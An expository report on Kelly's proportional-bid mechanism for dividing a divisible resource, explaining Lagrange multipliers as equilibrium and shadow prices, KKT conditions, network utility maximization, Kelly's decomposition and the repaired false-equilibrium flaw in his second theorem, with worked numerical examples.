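# Kelly Mechanisms: Lagrange Multipliers as Equilibrium Prices in Resource-Allocation Games

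## The problem of dividing a limited resource among people who value it differently

A Kelly mechanism is a way to sell a limited resource that can be divided into shares of any size. Each bidder offers a sum of money, and the seller divides the resource in proportion to the offers. If one bidder offers 3 and another offers 1, the first receives three quarters of the resource and the second one quarter, so both pay the same price per unit. The original case is a communication link that can carry only so much data per second, shared by several users who would all like to send more.

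Kelly mechanisms are named after Frank Kelly, a Cambridge mathematician who proposed the scheme in a 1997 paper on charging for network traffic. In his scheme, a network manager takes a bid from each user, sets a price for every link, and gives each user a data rate proportional to its bid. Kelly showed that this maximizes the users' total value if each user treats the prices as fixed. Each link's price is then a Lagrange multiplier, which measures the rate at which the maximum total value would rise with that link's capacity. In *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004) found that at most a quarter of this value is lost when users take into account how their own bids affect the prices.

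The same rule is also used outside networks. Economists call it a raffle, because a ticket buyer's chance of winning is proportional to the money spent on tickets, and they have analysed it as a way to raise money for charity. Computer scientists have used it to share time on a machine. Recent work, such as *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms* (Caragiannis, Fotakis and Skoulakis, 2026), also lists scheduling and blockchain systems as applications.

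### The allocation problem

A manager has an amount C of some divisible resource, and R bidders want it. The manager gives bidder r an amount x_r and can choose any nonnegative amounts that add up to no more than C.

Each bidder r has a utility function U_r, where U_r(x) is the value, in money, that the bidder places on receiving the amount x. If receiving nothing is worth 0 to a bidder and it would pay at most 3 for half of the link, its utility for half of the link is 3. The marginal utility U_r′(x) is the rate at which utility rises with x. A bidder with utility 4 ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm, has marginal utility 4/x. At x = 1/2 this is 8, so another hundredth of a unit is worth about 0.08 to the bidder.

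The theory assumes that utility rises with the amount received and is concave, so marginal utility never increases. File transfers fit this assumption well, because going from a very slow connection to a tolerable one matters more than going from a fast connection to a slightly faster one. Telephone calls do not fit it. Johari's (2004) MIT doctoral thesis, *Efficiency Loss in Market Mechanisms for Resource Allocation*, gives the example of a call that is worthless below some minimum data rate and gains nothing above it. Suppose two such calls each need 0.6 of a link of capacity 1. An even split ruins both calls. A price per unit does not help either, because each caller wants 0.6 or nothing (or, if the price is zero, 0.6 or more), so total demand never equals 1. Concavity rules out this kind of jump in demand.

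The manager's aim is to solve the following problem:

maximise U_1(x_1) + U_2(x_2) + … + U_R(x_R)

subject to x_1 + x_2 + … + x_R ≤ C, and every x_r ≥ 0.

A social optimum is an allocation that maximizes total utility. With capacity 1 and two bidders whose utilities are 3x and 2x, the social optimum gives everything to the first bidder, who values each unit at 3 while the second values it at 2. Total utility is then 3. An optimum always exists when utilities are continuous, and it is unique if they are strictly concave, meaning that marginal utility strictly decreases.

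The usual argument that the manager should maximize the sum of utilities, even when an even split might look fairer, relies on bidders being able to pay one another. Suppose two bidders with utilities 3x and 2x split the resource evenly, so the first gets value 1.5 and the second gets 1. If the first instead takes the whole resource and pays the second 1.2, the first ends up with 3 − 1.2 = 1.8 and the second with 1.2, so both are better off. Johari proves more generally that, as long as money can change hands freely, any allocation that falls short of the maximum sum can be changed to benefit someone and harm nobody. Economists call an allocation Pareto efficient if no such change is possible. Engineers sometimes take efficiency to mean only that the entire resource is used, and the even split is efficient in that sense but not Pareto efficient.

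Johari concedes a weakness in this argument. Adding up utilities assumes that a unit of money is worth the same to everyone, but people with different incomes value money differently. A bidder may have a high utility, measured in money, because it is rich. The sum also ignores how many people get a share at all, which a community may care about. The results on Kelly mechanisms set these objections aside and use total utility as the measure.

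### Why the manager cannot simply compute the answer

If the manager knew every utility function, the problem above would be routine, but in practice the functions are private. Bidders asked to report them have reasons to lie. If the resource is free, each bidder gains by exaggerating its utility, and if the manager charges bidders the value they report, each gains by understating it.

Before Kelly wrote, economists already had the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, under which no bidder can do better than to report truthfully. Every bidder reports a complete utility function, the manager computes the best allocation for the reported functions, and each bidder pays the loss that its presence causes to the others. But a utility function assigns a value to every possible amount, so describing one in full takes infinitely many numbers. Caragiannis and colleagues consider VCG completely impractical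 for dividing a resource for this reason. Jeffrey MacKie-Mason and Hal Varian had proposed a "smart market" for Internet capacity on VCG principles, but Johari objects that every link would have to carry out a complex calculation to decide whom to serve.

Kelly's scheme reduces communication in both directions, since each bidder sends a single number and the manager sends back a single price. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2009), in *Efficiency of Scalar-Parameterized Mechanisms*, treat these two limits as the central requirements for a mechanism on a large network. They also require the rule to be smooth in the bid, because otherwise a bidder could encode an arbitrary amount of information in the digits of one number, and the limit on bids would have no effect. Charging everyone the same price per unit also preserves anonymity, because the manager needs to know only the total demand at each price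 to find the right one.

A single bid cannot describe a bidder's whole utility function. A bid of 1 might come from a bidder whose utility rises steeply but who gains little beyond a small share, or from one whose utility rises gently and who would use the whole link. Whether the allocation is still efficient depends on how bidders choose their bids.

### Payoffs and the two kinds of bidder

A bidder's payoff is its utility minus its payment. If bidder r offers w_r and receives x_r, its payoff is

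U_r(x_r) − w_r.

A bidder that values its share at 3 and pays 2 for it has a payoff of 1. In the communications literature, the 3 is the bidder's "utility" and the 1 is its "payoff". Economists often call them "valuation" and "utility", and Caragiannis and colleagues follow the economists. The manager's objective counts utilities in the first sense but not payments, since a payment only moves money from a bidder to the manager.

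Every bidder wants the largest payoff it can get. The theory has two kinds of bidder, which differ in how they expect a change in their bid to affect the price.

A price taker treats the current price as fixed. In the earlier example, bids of 3 and 1 for a resource of capacity 1 set the price at 4 per unit. If the second bidder is a price taker and considers raising its bid from 1 to 2, it divides 2 by the price of 4 and expects to receive half of the resource.

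A price anticipator takes into account that its own bid moves the price. In the same position, it correctly reasons that a bid of 2 would raise total bids, and therefore the price, to 5, and so would buy only two fifths of the resource. Because an extra unit of money buys less than it would at the posted price, this bidder has a reason to bid less than a price taker would.

The difference between price taking and price anticipating matters more for larger bidders. Suppose that 1,000 bidders each offer 1 for a resource of capacity 1,000, so that the price is 1. A price taker that doubles its bid expects 2 units, while a price anticipator expects about 1.998. Price taking may therefore be a fair description of the Internet, with its enormous number of end users. Johari doubts that it holds everywhere. If network owners sell capacity in bulk to a handful of service providers, each buyer is large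 enough to affect the price, and electricity markets often have only a few competing firms at any one point of the grid.

*Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games* (2026), which studies repeated bidding in the Kelly mechanism, defines price takers as bidders unaware of the allocation rule and price anticipators as bidders aware of it. However, a small bidder may know the rule and still ignore its own effect on the price because that effect is negligible. The mathematics depends only on whether the bidder includes the effect in its calculation.

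### Nash equilibrium and the efficiency ratio

When bidders anticipate how their bids affect the price, each one's best bid depends on the others' bids, so they are playing a game. A Nash equilibrium is a set of bids from which no bidder can gain by changing only its own bid. For example, suppose two bidders each have utility 4x, capacity is 1, and each bids 1. Each receives half the resource, worth 2, and pays 1, for a payoff of 1. If one bidder raised its bid to 2, it would receive two thirds, and its payoff would fall to 8/3 − 2, or about 0.67. If it cut its bid to 1/2, it would receive one third, for a payoff of about 0.83. No other bid would give it a payoff above 1, so the two bids form a Nash equilibrium.

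The equilibrium concept describes a resting point but not how bidders get there. It also presumes, at least formally, that bidders know one another's payoff functions, even though the problem assumes that utilities are private. Johari partly defends the concept by pointing out that in mechanisms of this type, a bidder can generally check whether its bid is the best one from that bid and the price alone. This makes an equilibrium easier to recognise, but it does not explain how bidders would find it.

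The efficiency ratio of an equilibrium is its total utility divided by the total utility at the social optimum, so a ratio of 1 means that no utility is lost. If the capacity is 1 and two price anticipators have utilities 3x and 2x, they receive three fifths and two fifths of the resource at equilibrium. Their total utility is 9/5 + 4/5 = 2.6, and the maximum possible is 3, so the efficiency ratio is about 0.87.

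Researchers report the efficiency of an equilibrium in several forms, often as the "price of anarchy", a computer science term for the damage that selfish behaviour does to a system. Caragiannis and colleagues define it as the optimal total value divided by the total value at equilibrium, so the Kelly mechanism's worst case is 4/3. Johari and Tsitsiklis state the same worst case as a loss of 25%. Both correspond to an efficiency ratio of 3/4.

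### A running example

Most of the calculations that follow use the same example. Two bidders share a capacity of 1. Bidder 1 has utility 4 ln x and bidder 2 has utility ln x.

Their marginal utilities are 4/x and 1/x, so when both hold the same amount, bidder 1 values a small increase four times as much as bidder 2 does. Going from a quarter of the resource to half of it is worth 4 ln 2, or about 2.77, to bidder 1 and about 0.69 to bidder 2. An even split cannot be the social optimum, because moving 0.01 from bidder 2 to bidder 1 would add about 0.08 to bidder 1's utility and take about 0.02 from bidder 2's.

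Logarithmic utilities keep the algebra short, but they are odd as sums of money because log x is negative for x below 1 and falls to minus infinity at zero. This does not affect prices or allocations, which depend only on marginal utilities. Marginal utility grows without limit near zero, so both bidders always buy some of the resource.

The example's logarithmic utilities are unsuitable for efficiency ratios because, with a capacity of 1, total utility is negative however the manager splits the resource. If an equilibrium had total utility −4 and the optimum had −2, their ratio would be 2, as though the equilibrium were twice as good. Adding 10 to each bidder's utility would change the ratio to 16/18, or about 0.89, without changing any bids. Johari and Tsitsiklis's theorem on the 25% loss avoids this problem by requiring each bidder's utility for receiving nothing to be at least zero, a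 condition that ln x violates. Linear utilities such as 3x and 2x satisfy it, so this report uses them instead of logarithms for efficiency ratios.

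## The Lagrange multiplier of a capacity constraint as a price

The manager can solve this problem by dropping the capacity limit and charging for capacity instead. If the charge is too low, the bidders together want more than C, and if it is too high, some of the resource goes unused. When utilities are concave, there is a charge at which the amounts the bidders want can add up to exactly C, and the resulting allocation is a social optimum. That charge is the Lagrange multiplier of the capacity constraint.

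### The conditions for one resource

The manager's problem, or welfare problem, limits the sum of the bidders' amounts to at most C. The tutorial *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* turns an inequality of this kind into an equation by adding a slack variable z ≥ 0, which here is the unused part of the resource:

x_1 + … + x_R + z = C.

The Lagrangian is the objective minus a number μ times the amount by which the left side exceeds the right:

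L = U_1(x_1) + … + U_R(x_R) − μ(x_1 + … + x_R + z − C).

For any allocation that satisfies the equation, the bracket is zero and L equals total utility, whatever μ is. Rearranging the terms gives

L = [U_1(x_1) − μx_1] + … + [U_R(x_R) − μx_R] − μz + μC.

Each square bracket now contains only one bidder's amount, so we can maximise L one bidder at a time. The method is to find a value of μ at which these separate choices also satisfy the equation.

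If μ were negative, the slack term −μz would make L grow without limit as z grew, so μ must be at least zero. If μ is positive, the best z is 0 and the resource is fully used, so some of it can be left over only when μ = 0.

Each bidder's term, U_r(x_r) − μx_r, has slope U_r′(x_r) − μ. If the best amount is positive, the slope there must be zero, so U_r′(x_r) = μ. If the best amount is zero, the slope at zero cannot be positive, so U_r′(0) ≤ μ. To cover both cases in one formula, let ν_r be the amount by which bidder r's marginal utility falls short of μ. It is the multiplier on the constraint x_r ≥ 0. The solution then satisfies four conditions, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions:

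1. Feasibility: every x_r ≥ 0, and x_1 + … + x_R ≤ C.
2. Stationarity: U_r′(x_r) = μ − ν_r for every bidder.
3. Dual feasibility: μ ≥ 0 and every ν_r ≥ 0. No bidder's marginal utility is therefore greater than μ.
4. Complementary slackness: μ(C − x_1 − … − x_R) = 0, and ν_r x_r = 0 for every bidder. A resource with spare capacity therefore has multiplier zero, and a bidder with a positive amount has marginal utility exactly equal to μ.

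For the two bidders with utilities 3x and 2x and a capacity of 1, the optimum gives everything to the first bidder, so μ = 3. The second bidder gets nothing, and its marginal utility of 2 is 1 less than μ, so ν_2 = 1.

### Why the conditions are enough, and when a multiplier exists

Suppose an allocation x and a multiplier μ satisfy all four conditions, and let y be any other feasible allocation. Write U(x) for total utility at x and S(x) for the sum of the amounts. Then

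U(y) ≤ U(y) + μ(C − S(y)) ≤ U(x) + μ(C − S(x)) = U(x).

The first inequality holds because μ is not negative and y uses at most C. The last equality is complementary slackness. The middle inequality requires concavity, because stationarity and complementary slackness determine only the slope of U_r(x_r) − μx_r at the bidder's amount. That slope is zero if the amount is positive and at most zero if the bidder gets nothing. If the function is concave, this slope condition makes x_r the best amount overall.

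Without concavity, the conditions can hold at an allocation that does not maximize total utility. Suppose two bidders each have utility x² and share a capacity of 1. At the even split, both marginal utilities equal 1, so μ = 1 satisfies all four conditions. Total utility there is 1/2, but giving everything to one bidder yields 1.

The argument so far shows that an allocation with a multiplier is optimal. The converse fails for some concave problems, which have an optimum but no multiplier. Suppose a single bidder has utility √x and the capacity is 0. The only feasible amount, 0, is optimal, but the marginal utility 1/(2√x) grows without limit as x approaches 0, so no finite μ can be at least as large as the marginal utility there.

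Slater's condition rules out such cases by requiring some allocation that satisfies the constraints with room to spare. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, show that a multiplier then exists at every optimum of a convex problem. They add that linear constraints need no spare room if some feasible allocation lies inside the region where the objective is defined, not on its edge. In the √x example, the only feasible amount is on the edge. Any resource with positive capacity C meets Slater's condition, which Johari verifies by giving every bidder nothing, leaving all of C free.

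Johari also shows that the multiplier is unique if utilities are strictly increasing and differentiable. Suppose two different values of μ both satisfied the conditions. Every bidder that received something at the higher value would need a lower marginal utility at the lower value, so it would receive strictly more. The total at the lower value would then exceed C.

His proof assumes that marginal utility at zero is finite, which is false for logarithmic utility. The running example still works, because when marginal utility grows without limit near zero, every bidder receives a positive amount and the condition for bidders who receive nothing never applies.

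### The running example and the value of extra capacity

In the running example, the marginal utilities are 4/x_1 and 1/x_2. Both bidders receive a positive amount at the social optimum, so both marginal utilities equal μ, which gives x_1 = 4/μ and x_2 = 1/μ. Utilities are strictly increasing, so the optimum uses the whole resource and 5/μ = 1. Therefore μ = 5, and the social optimum is (0.8, 0.2).

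Total utility at the allocation (0.8, 0.2) is 4 ln 0.8 + ln 0.2, or about −2.50. An even split gives about −3.47, and (0.7, 0.3) gives about −2.63.

The multiplier also measures what more capacity would be worth, which is why economists call it a shadow price. With capacity C the same calculation gives amounts of 0.8C and 0.2C, so the best total utility is

V(C) = 4 ln(0.8C) + ln(0.2C) = V(1) + 5 ln C.

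Its slope is 5/C, which is the multiplier at capacity C. Raising capacity from 1 to 1.1 adds 5 ln 1.1, or about 0.477, close to the estimate of 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Who receives the first small piece of the extra capacity makes almost no difference, since both bidders value it at 5 per unit.

The estimate is slightly too high, and for concave utilities it can never be too low. Repeating the chain of inequalities above with a new capacity C′ gives

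V(C′) ≤ V(C) + μ(C′ − C).

Boyd and Vandenberghe use this bound to show that if μ is small, extra capacity cannot raise the optimal value much, and if μ is large, a cut in capacity is certain to lower it substantially. In the example, cutting capacity from 1 to 0.9 lowers the optimal value by about 0.527, more than the estimated 0.5. But a large μ does not guarantee a large gain from a large expansion. Doubling the capacity adds 5 ln 2, or about 3.47, compared with an estimate of 5 based on the multiplier.

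If V has a kink at the capacity, the multiplier is not unique. Suppose the only bidder values the resource at 3 per unit up to an amount of 1 and at 1 per unit beyond it, and the capacity is exactly 1. Adding a little capacity raises the total value by 1 per unit, and removing a little lowers it by 3 per unit, so every μ from 1 to 3 satisfies the conditions. Johari's assumption that utilities are differentiable excludes this case.

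The same number works as an ordinary price. If the manager charges 5 per unit and lets each bidder buy as much as it likes, bidder 1 maximises 4 ln x − 5x and buys 0.8, while bidder 2 maximises ln x − 5x and buys 0.2. They pay 4 and 1, and the link is full. Neither bidder needs to know the capacity or the other's utility, but the manager needs to know the price, and the calculation above used the utility functions to find it.

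### Networks

Kelly's model has many links, and link j has capacity C_j. Each bidder has a fixed route, which is a set of links. A bidder that sends data at rate x_r uses x_r of the capacity of every link on its route. The welfare problem therefore has one constraint per link: the total rate of all bidders whose routes include link j is at most C_j.

Each constraint has its own multiplier μ_j. Chiang (2005), in *Network Utility Maximization*, groups the terms of the network's Lagrangian by bidder, as in the case of one resource. Bidder r's term is

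U_r(x_r) − (sum of μ_j over the links on its route) × x_r.

The multipliers add up because one more unit of data along a route takes up a unit of capacity on every link it crosses. The sum is the route price, p_r. Yang and Hajek (2007), in *VCG-Kelly Mechanisms for Allocation of Divisible Goods*, write the optimality conditions for a network in two lines:

U_r′(x_r) ≤ p_r, with equality if x_r > 0, for every bidder r;

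μ_j ≥ 0, with equality if link j has spare capacity, for every link j.

Together with the capacity limits, these are the same four conditions as before, with the ν_r left implicit.

Massoulié (2021), in *Network resource allocation*, introduces the network model with two links of capacity 1. Suppose that one bidder's route uses both links, that each link also has a bidder of its own, and that all three have utility ln x. Let x_0 be the rate on the long route and x_1 and x_2 the rates on the short ones. The conditions are

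1/x_0 = μ_1 + μ_2, 1/x_1 = μ_1, 1/x_2 = μ_2, x_0 + x_1 = 1, x_0 + x_2 = 1.

The last two equations make x_1 and x_2 equal, so μ_1 and μ_2 are equal too. If μ is their common value, then x_0 = 1/(2μ) and x_1 = 1/μ, which add up to 1 when μ = 3/2. The long route gets 1/3 and each short route gets 2/3.

All three bidders have the same utility function, but the one on the long route gets half as much as each of the others because its route price is 3 and theirs is 3/2. Giving it another 0.01 would take 0.01 from each of the two short routes. At the optimum, its marginal utility of 3 equals their combined marginal utility of 3/2 + 3/2. An even split of 1/2 each would also fill both links, but total utility would fall from about −1.91 to about −2.08.

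Each link's multiplier is the shadow price of that link's capacity. If the first link's capacity rises to 1.1 and the second stays at 1, the optimal rates become about 0.349 on the long route, 0.751 on the first short route and 0.651 on the second. Total utility rises by about 0.141, compared with the 3/2 × 0.1 = 0.15 estimated from the first link's multiplier. The bidder on the second short route gets a slightly lower rate, because the long route takes part of the new capacity and therefore uses more of the second link as well.

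If the running example's two bidders both use two links in series, with capacities 1 and 2, their rates must add up to at most 1 on the first link and at most 2 on the second. The optimum is still (0.8, 0.2), which leaves half of the second link idle. Expanding that link would add nothing to total utility, so its multiplier is 0. The first link's multiplier is 5, and both bidders have a route price of 5 + 0 = 5. A multiplier of zero causes no difficulty in the welfare problem, but a link that nobody pays for complicates the game between price anticipators.

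If both links had capacity 1, the conditions would determine only the sum μ_1 + μ_2 = 5. The values (5, 0), (2.5, 2.5) and (1, 4) would all be valid, because widening only one link would not increase the route's capacity. The choice would not affect the bidders, who pay only the route price. Yang and Hajek obtain unique link multipliers by assuming that each link has at least two bidders that use no other link and whose marginal utility grows without limit as their allocation approaches zero. Such a bidder always receives a positive allocation, so its marginal utility determines the link's multiplier.

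### Kelly's decomposition

To compute the route prices this way, the manager would need the utility functions, which are private. The first theorem of Kelly's 1997 paper removes this requirement by splitting the welfare problem, which he calls the system problem, into one problem for each bidder and one for the network.

Bidder r takes the price p_r per unit as given and chooses how much to pay in total. A payment of w_r buys w_r/p_r units, so its problem is to choose w_r ≥ 0 to

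maximise U_r(w_r/p_r) − w_r.

The network receives the payments and chooses the rates to

maximise w_1 ln x_1 + … + w_R ln x_R

subject to the capacity of every link. The utility functions do not appear in the network's problem. In their place are the functions w_r ln x_r, which the network builds from the bids. Yang and Hajek call these surrogate valuation functions, and the term used here is surrogate utilities. On a single link the solution of the network's problem is to divide the capacity in proportion to the bids.

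Chiang states the theorem for utilities that are increasing, strictly concave and twice differentiable. There exist prices p_r, payments w_r and rates x_r, with w_r = p_r x_r, such that each payment solves its bidder's problem, and the rates solve the network's problem and are the unique solution of the system problem.

The proof shows that the social optimum also satisfies the optimality conditions of the bidders and the network. Let μ_j be the link multipliers at the social optimum, p_r the sum of the μ_j on route r, and w_r = p_r x_r bidder r's payment. If w_r is positive, the slope of the bidder's payoff with respect to w_r is U_r′(x_r)/p_r − 1, which is zero because U_r′(x_r) = p_r at the optimum. If x_r = 0, then U_r′(0) ≤ p_r and the bidder does best to pay nothing. The network's objective is concave, and its optimality condition for a bidder with a positive payment is that w_r/x_r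 equals the sum of the multipliers on the route. The μ_j satisfy this condition because w_r/x_r = p_r. The same allocation therefore solves the system problem, each bidder's problem and the network's problem.

The price per unit is all that a bidder needs to know about the network and the other bidders. As Yang and Hajek describe it, the network's problem does not involve the utility functions, and the bidders' problems do not involve the network's layout.

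A single bid gives the network enough information because the surrogate utility only has to match the slope of the true one at the optimal amount. The slope of w ln x is w/x, which equals U_r′(x) at that amount when w = xU_r′(x). Suppose that two bidders on a link of capacity 1 have utilities 4√x and 2√x. Their marginal utilities are 2/√x_1 and 1/√x_2, which are equal when x_1 is four times x_2. The optimum is again (0.8, 0.2), but the multiplier is now about 2.24 and the payments are about 1.79 and 0.45. The first bidder's surrogate, 1.79 ln x, is a poor approximation of 4√x overall, since it is negative for all x below 1, but the two have the same slope at x = 0.8. In the running example the surrogate and the true utility are identical, because a bidder with utility 4 ln x buys 4/p at any price p and so always spends 4.

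By the theorem, suitable prices exist, but not every consistent set of prices, payments and rates is optimal, because w_r = p_r x_r does not restrict the price quoted to a bidder that pays nothing and receives nothing. Suppose the network quotes a price of 10 to the bidder with utility 3x and a price of 2 to the bidder with utility 2x. The first bidder pays nothing. The second breaks even at any payment, so paying 2 is one of its best choices, and the network then gives it the whole link. Both bidders have made a best choice at their prices and the network has solved its problem, but total utility is 2 when it could be 3. To rule this out, the network has to quote each route the sum of its links' multipliers, even if the route carries no traffic. Here both bidders would be quoted a price of 2, and the first would want to buy.

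The solution of the network's problem is what Chiang calls proportionally fair per unit charge, which means that no feasible change makes the sum of the bidders' percentage gains and losses, weighted by their payments, positive. In the network with one long route and two short ones, each bidder pays 1, because the route price times the rate is 3 × 1/3 on the long route and 3/2 × 2/3 on each short one. Moving to an even split would raise the long route's rate by 50% and lower each short route's by 25%, a sum of zero. The total payment of 3 also equals the sum of each link's multiplier times its capacity, 3/2 + 3/2. This equality holds in general, since links with spare capacity have multiplier zero.

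### The dual problem as a search for prices

The decomposition identifies the right prices but not a way to calculate them. The dual problem provides one by treating the prices as unknowns. For one resource, the dual function g(μ) is the value of the Lagrangian when each bidder chooses the amount that is best for it at price μ ≥ 0, ignoring the capacity limit. It equals the sum of the bidders' payoffs plus μC, the revenue from selling the whole capacity at that price.

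The dual function g is at least the maximum total utility for every price μ ≥ 0, because the first step of the earlier chain of inequalities holds for every feasible allocation. Boyd and Vandenberghe call this inequality weak duality. The dual problem is to find the price that minimizes g, and they use the term strong duality when that minimum equals the maximum total utility. Slater's condition guarantees strong duality for concave utilities.

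In the running example, bidder 1 buys 4/μ and bidder 2 buys 1/μ, so

g(μ) = 4 ln 4 − 5 ln μ − 5 + μ.

| Price μ | Bidder 1 wants | Bidder 2 wants | Total demand | g(μ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.250 | 1.250 | −2.386 |
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 1.000 | −2.502 |
| 6 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.833 | −2.414 |

The minimum is at μ = 5, where g equals the total utility at the social optimum. The slope of g is 1 − 5/μ, which is capacity minus total demand. At a price of 4, the bidders want more than the link can carry, so the slope is negative and raising the price lowers g. At a price of 6, the link has spare capacity, so the slope is positive and reducing the price lowers g. The manager can therefore tell which way to move the price from the sign of excess demand alone. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, base one of their two classes of algorithm on the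 dual form of the network's problem.

In a network, g contains a price for every link, and its slope in the direction of μ_j is the spare capacity of link j. The network's own problem has a dual as well, which Chiang writes using only the payments, the routes and the capacities: choose link prices μ_j ≥ 0 to

maximise the sum over bidders of w_r ln p_r, minus the sum over links of μ_j C_j,

where p_r is again the route price. For one link with total payments W, the best price is W/C, and payments of 4 and 1 on a link of capacity 1 give μ = 5. For the long route and the two short ones, with payments of 1 each, the first link's condition is 1/(μ_1 + μ_2) + 1/μ_1 = 1, and the second link's is the same with the two prices exchanged. Both hold at μ_1 = μ_2 = 3/2. The rates then follow by dividing each payment by its route price.

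Without concavity, the minimum of g can exceed the best total utility, and the search then ends at a price that does not support an optimum. Suppose the two telephone calls that each need 0.6 of a link of capacity 1 are each worth 1 if carried and 0 otherwise. The link can carry only one call, so the best total utility is 1. The dual function has its minimum at a price of 5/3, where it equals 5/3. At that price, 0.6 of the link costs exactly 1, so each caller is indifferent to buying it, and total demand can be 0, 0.6 or 1.2 but not 1.

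## Kelly's bidding rule when bidders take the price as given

Finding the right price through the dual problem takes many rounds, because the manager has to quote a price, observe demand and adjust. Under Kelly's rule, the bidders name their payments first, and the manager computes the price with one division.

### From bids to a price

Each bidder r offers a payment w_r ≥ 0 for a share of a resource of capacity C. Johari and Tsitsiklis derive the price from two requirements: the manager charges everyone the same price p per unit, so that a payment of w_r buys w_r/p units, and it allocates the whole capacity. The amounts then add up to C only if

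p = (w_1 + … + w_R)/C,

and bidder r receives

x_r = w_r/p = C × w_r/(w_1 + … + w_R).

If at least one bid is positive, exactly one price meets both requirements. If every bid is zero, no price does.

Johari interprets a bid as a demand curve. By bidding w, a bidder commits to taking w/p units at any price p, so a bid of 4 means a demand of 1 unit at a price of 4 and 0.4 units at a price of 10. The manager adds up these curves and picks the price at which total demand equals C. The economist Robert Wilson had already studied auctions of divisible goods in which bidders submit whole demand curves, a model that others later applied to Treasury auctions. Under Kelly's rule, each bidder can describe its curve with only one number, so the description is usually wrong at most prices. For example, a bidder with utility 4√x wants 4/p² units at price p. When the price is about 2.24, it wants 0.8 units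 and bids about 1.79. At a price of 4, it would want only 0.25 units, but the same bid would commit it to about 0.45.

The rule gives the same allocation as the surrogate problem from Kelly's decomposition, which is to maximise the sum of the w_r ln x_r within the capacity C. Let λ be the multiplier on the capacity constraint. At the optimum, each bidder with a positive bid has w_r/x_r = λ, so x_r = w_r/λ. Since the amounts add up to C, λ = (w_1 + … + w_R)/C, which is the price p. The price is therefore the rate at which the maximum rises with capacity, or the shadow price of capacity for bidders whose utilities are w_r ln x_r.

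Caragiannis and colleagues build a family of mechanisms by replacing the logarithm with other concave functions. A bid θ stands for the utility θf(x), where the manager fixes f in advance, and the multiplier of the resulting problem is the price per unit. At that price, every bidder receives exactly the amount it would choose if θf(x) were its true utility. A bidder pays the price times the amount, which is θf′(x)x. This equals the bid θ for every x only if f′(x) = 1/x, so the logarithm is the only choice of f for which bidders always pay exactly what they bid.

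The price equals the surrogate problem's multiplier for any bids, even ones that reflect the true utilities badly. In the running example, if both bidders bid 2, the price is 4 and each gets half of the resource. Their marginal utilities at that allocation are 8 and 2, and the multiplier at the social optimum is 5. For the price to equal the multiplier at the social optimum, the bids have to fit the utilities, as they do when bidders take the price as given.

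### Why competitive equilibrium and social optimum coincide

A competitive equilibrium consists of bids w_1, …, w_R and a price p > 0 such that each bid w_r maximises U_r(w_r/p) − w_r with p held fixed, and p = (w_1 + … + w_R)/C. Johari and Tsitsiklis prove, as a version of Kelly's result for one resource, that if every utility function is concave, strictly increasing and continuously differentiable, then a competitive equilibrium exists, its price is unique, and the amounts w_r/p are a social optimum.

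The proof compares two lists of conditions. The first comes from the slope of a price taker's payoff, U_r′(w_r/p)/p − 1, as in the proof of Kelly's decomposition. Because the payoff is concave in the bid, every bid is optimal exactly when the first two conditions in the left column below hold.

The right column lists the optimality conditions for the welfare problem. Two of them are simpler here because utilities are strictly increasing. At an optimum, some bidder receives a positive amount and has positive marginal utility, so μ > 0. By complementary slackness, all capacity is then allocated.

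| | Competitive equilibrium: bids w, price p | Social optimum: amounts x, multiplier μ |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder with a positive amount | U_r′(w_r/p) = p | U_r′(x_r) = μ |
| Bidder with nothing | U_r′(0) ≤ p | U_r′(0) ≤ μ |
| Capacity | w_1/p + … + w_R/p = C | x_1 + … + x_R = C |
| Sign | p > 0 | μ > 0 |

Given a competitive equilibrium, setting x_r = w_r/p and μ = p turns every line on the left into the line on its right. Because utilities are concave, the conditions on the right are sufficient for x to be a social optimum. Conversely, given a social optimum x and its multiplier μ, setting p = μ and w_r = μx_r turns every line on the right into the line on its left, so these bids and this price are a competitive equilibrium.

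The second direction also proves that an equilibrium exists, since a social optimum always exists and has a multiplier when capacity is positive. The price is unique because the multiplier is unique. The bids are also unique if utilities are strictly concave, but not in general. For example, if two bidders both have utility 3x and share a capacity of 1, the price is 3, and any bids that add up to 3 form a competitive equilibrium.

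In the running example, the bidders want to spend 4 and 1 at any price, so they bid 4 and 1. The price is (4 + 1)/1 = 5, which equals the multiplier at the social optimum, and the bidders receive 4/5 = 0.8 and 1/5 = 0.2.

The calculation above is unusually easy because the bids do not depend on the price. With utilities 4√x and 2√x they do, and price takers bid 4/p and 1/p. If both expect a price of 2, they bid 2 and 0.5, and the manager has to charge the sum, 2.5. Their expectation is correct only if 4/p + 1/p = p, which gives p = √5, or about 2.24.

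With utilities 3x and 2x, the equilibrium price is 3 and the bids are 3 and 0. At that price, bidder 1 breaks even whatever it bids, so every bid is equally good for it. The second equilibrium condition fixes its bid at 3, since the price can be 3 only if the bids add up to 3. Johari analyzes this case for any two linear utilities and finds that neither bidder gains anything at the competitive equilibrium. Total utility is as large as possible, and the manager collects all of it as revenue.

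### The false equilibrium in Kelly's second theorem

The second theorem of Kelly's 1997 paper concerns the equilibrium between the bidders and the network. As first printed, it contained an error that allowed a false equilibrium in which nobody bids and nobody receives anything.

Suppose that bidders with utilities 3x and 2x face a quoted price of 10. Each values a unit at less than 10, so each does best to pay nothing. With all payments at zero, the surrogate objective is zero for every allocation, so allocating nothing is as good a solution as any other. Each payment also equals the price times the amount, since 0 = 10 × 0. The bidders and the network have all solved their own problems, yet total utility is 0 when it could be 3.

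The error arose because the theorem did not require the price to solve the dual of the surrogate problem. For one resource with total payments W, the dual is to choose μ ≥ 0 to maximise W ln μ − μC. If nobody pays, W is zero and the solution is μ = 0, so a price of 10 does not solve the dual. Ramesh Johari found the gap, and the repaired theorem requires positive prices that solve the dual. This excludes the price of 10, and also a price of 0, which solves the dual when nobody pays but leaves w_r/p undefined. It follows that somebody pays and that the price is W/C. Johari and Tsitsiklis include both requirements in their definition of competitive equilibrium.

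The example also shows what dual feasibility adds to the other optimality conditions. For a bidder that receives a positive amount, complementary slackness equates marginal utility with the multiplier. For a bidder that receives nothing, the only remaining check is that its marginal utility must not exceed the multiplier. Both bidders fail this check in the false equilibrium. The resource is idle, so its multiplier must be zero, and their marginal utilities of 3 and 2 are above that. They seem to pass only if 10 is used as the multiplier.

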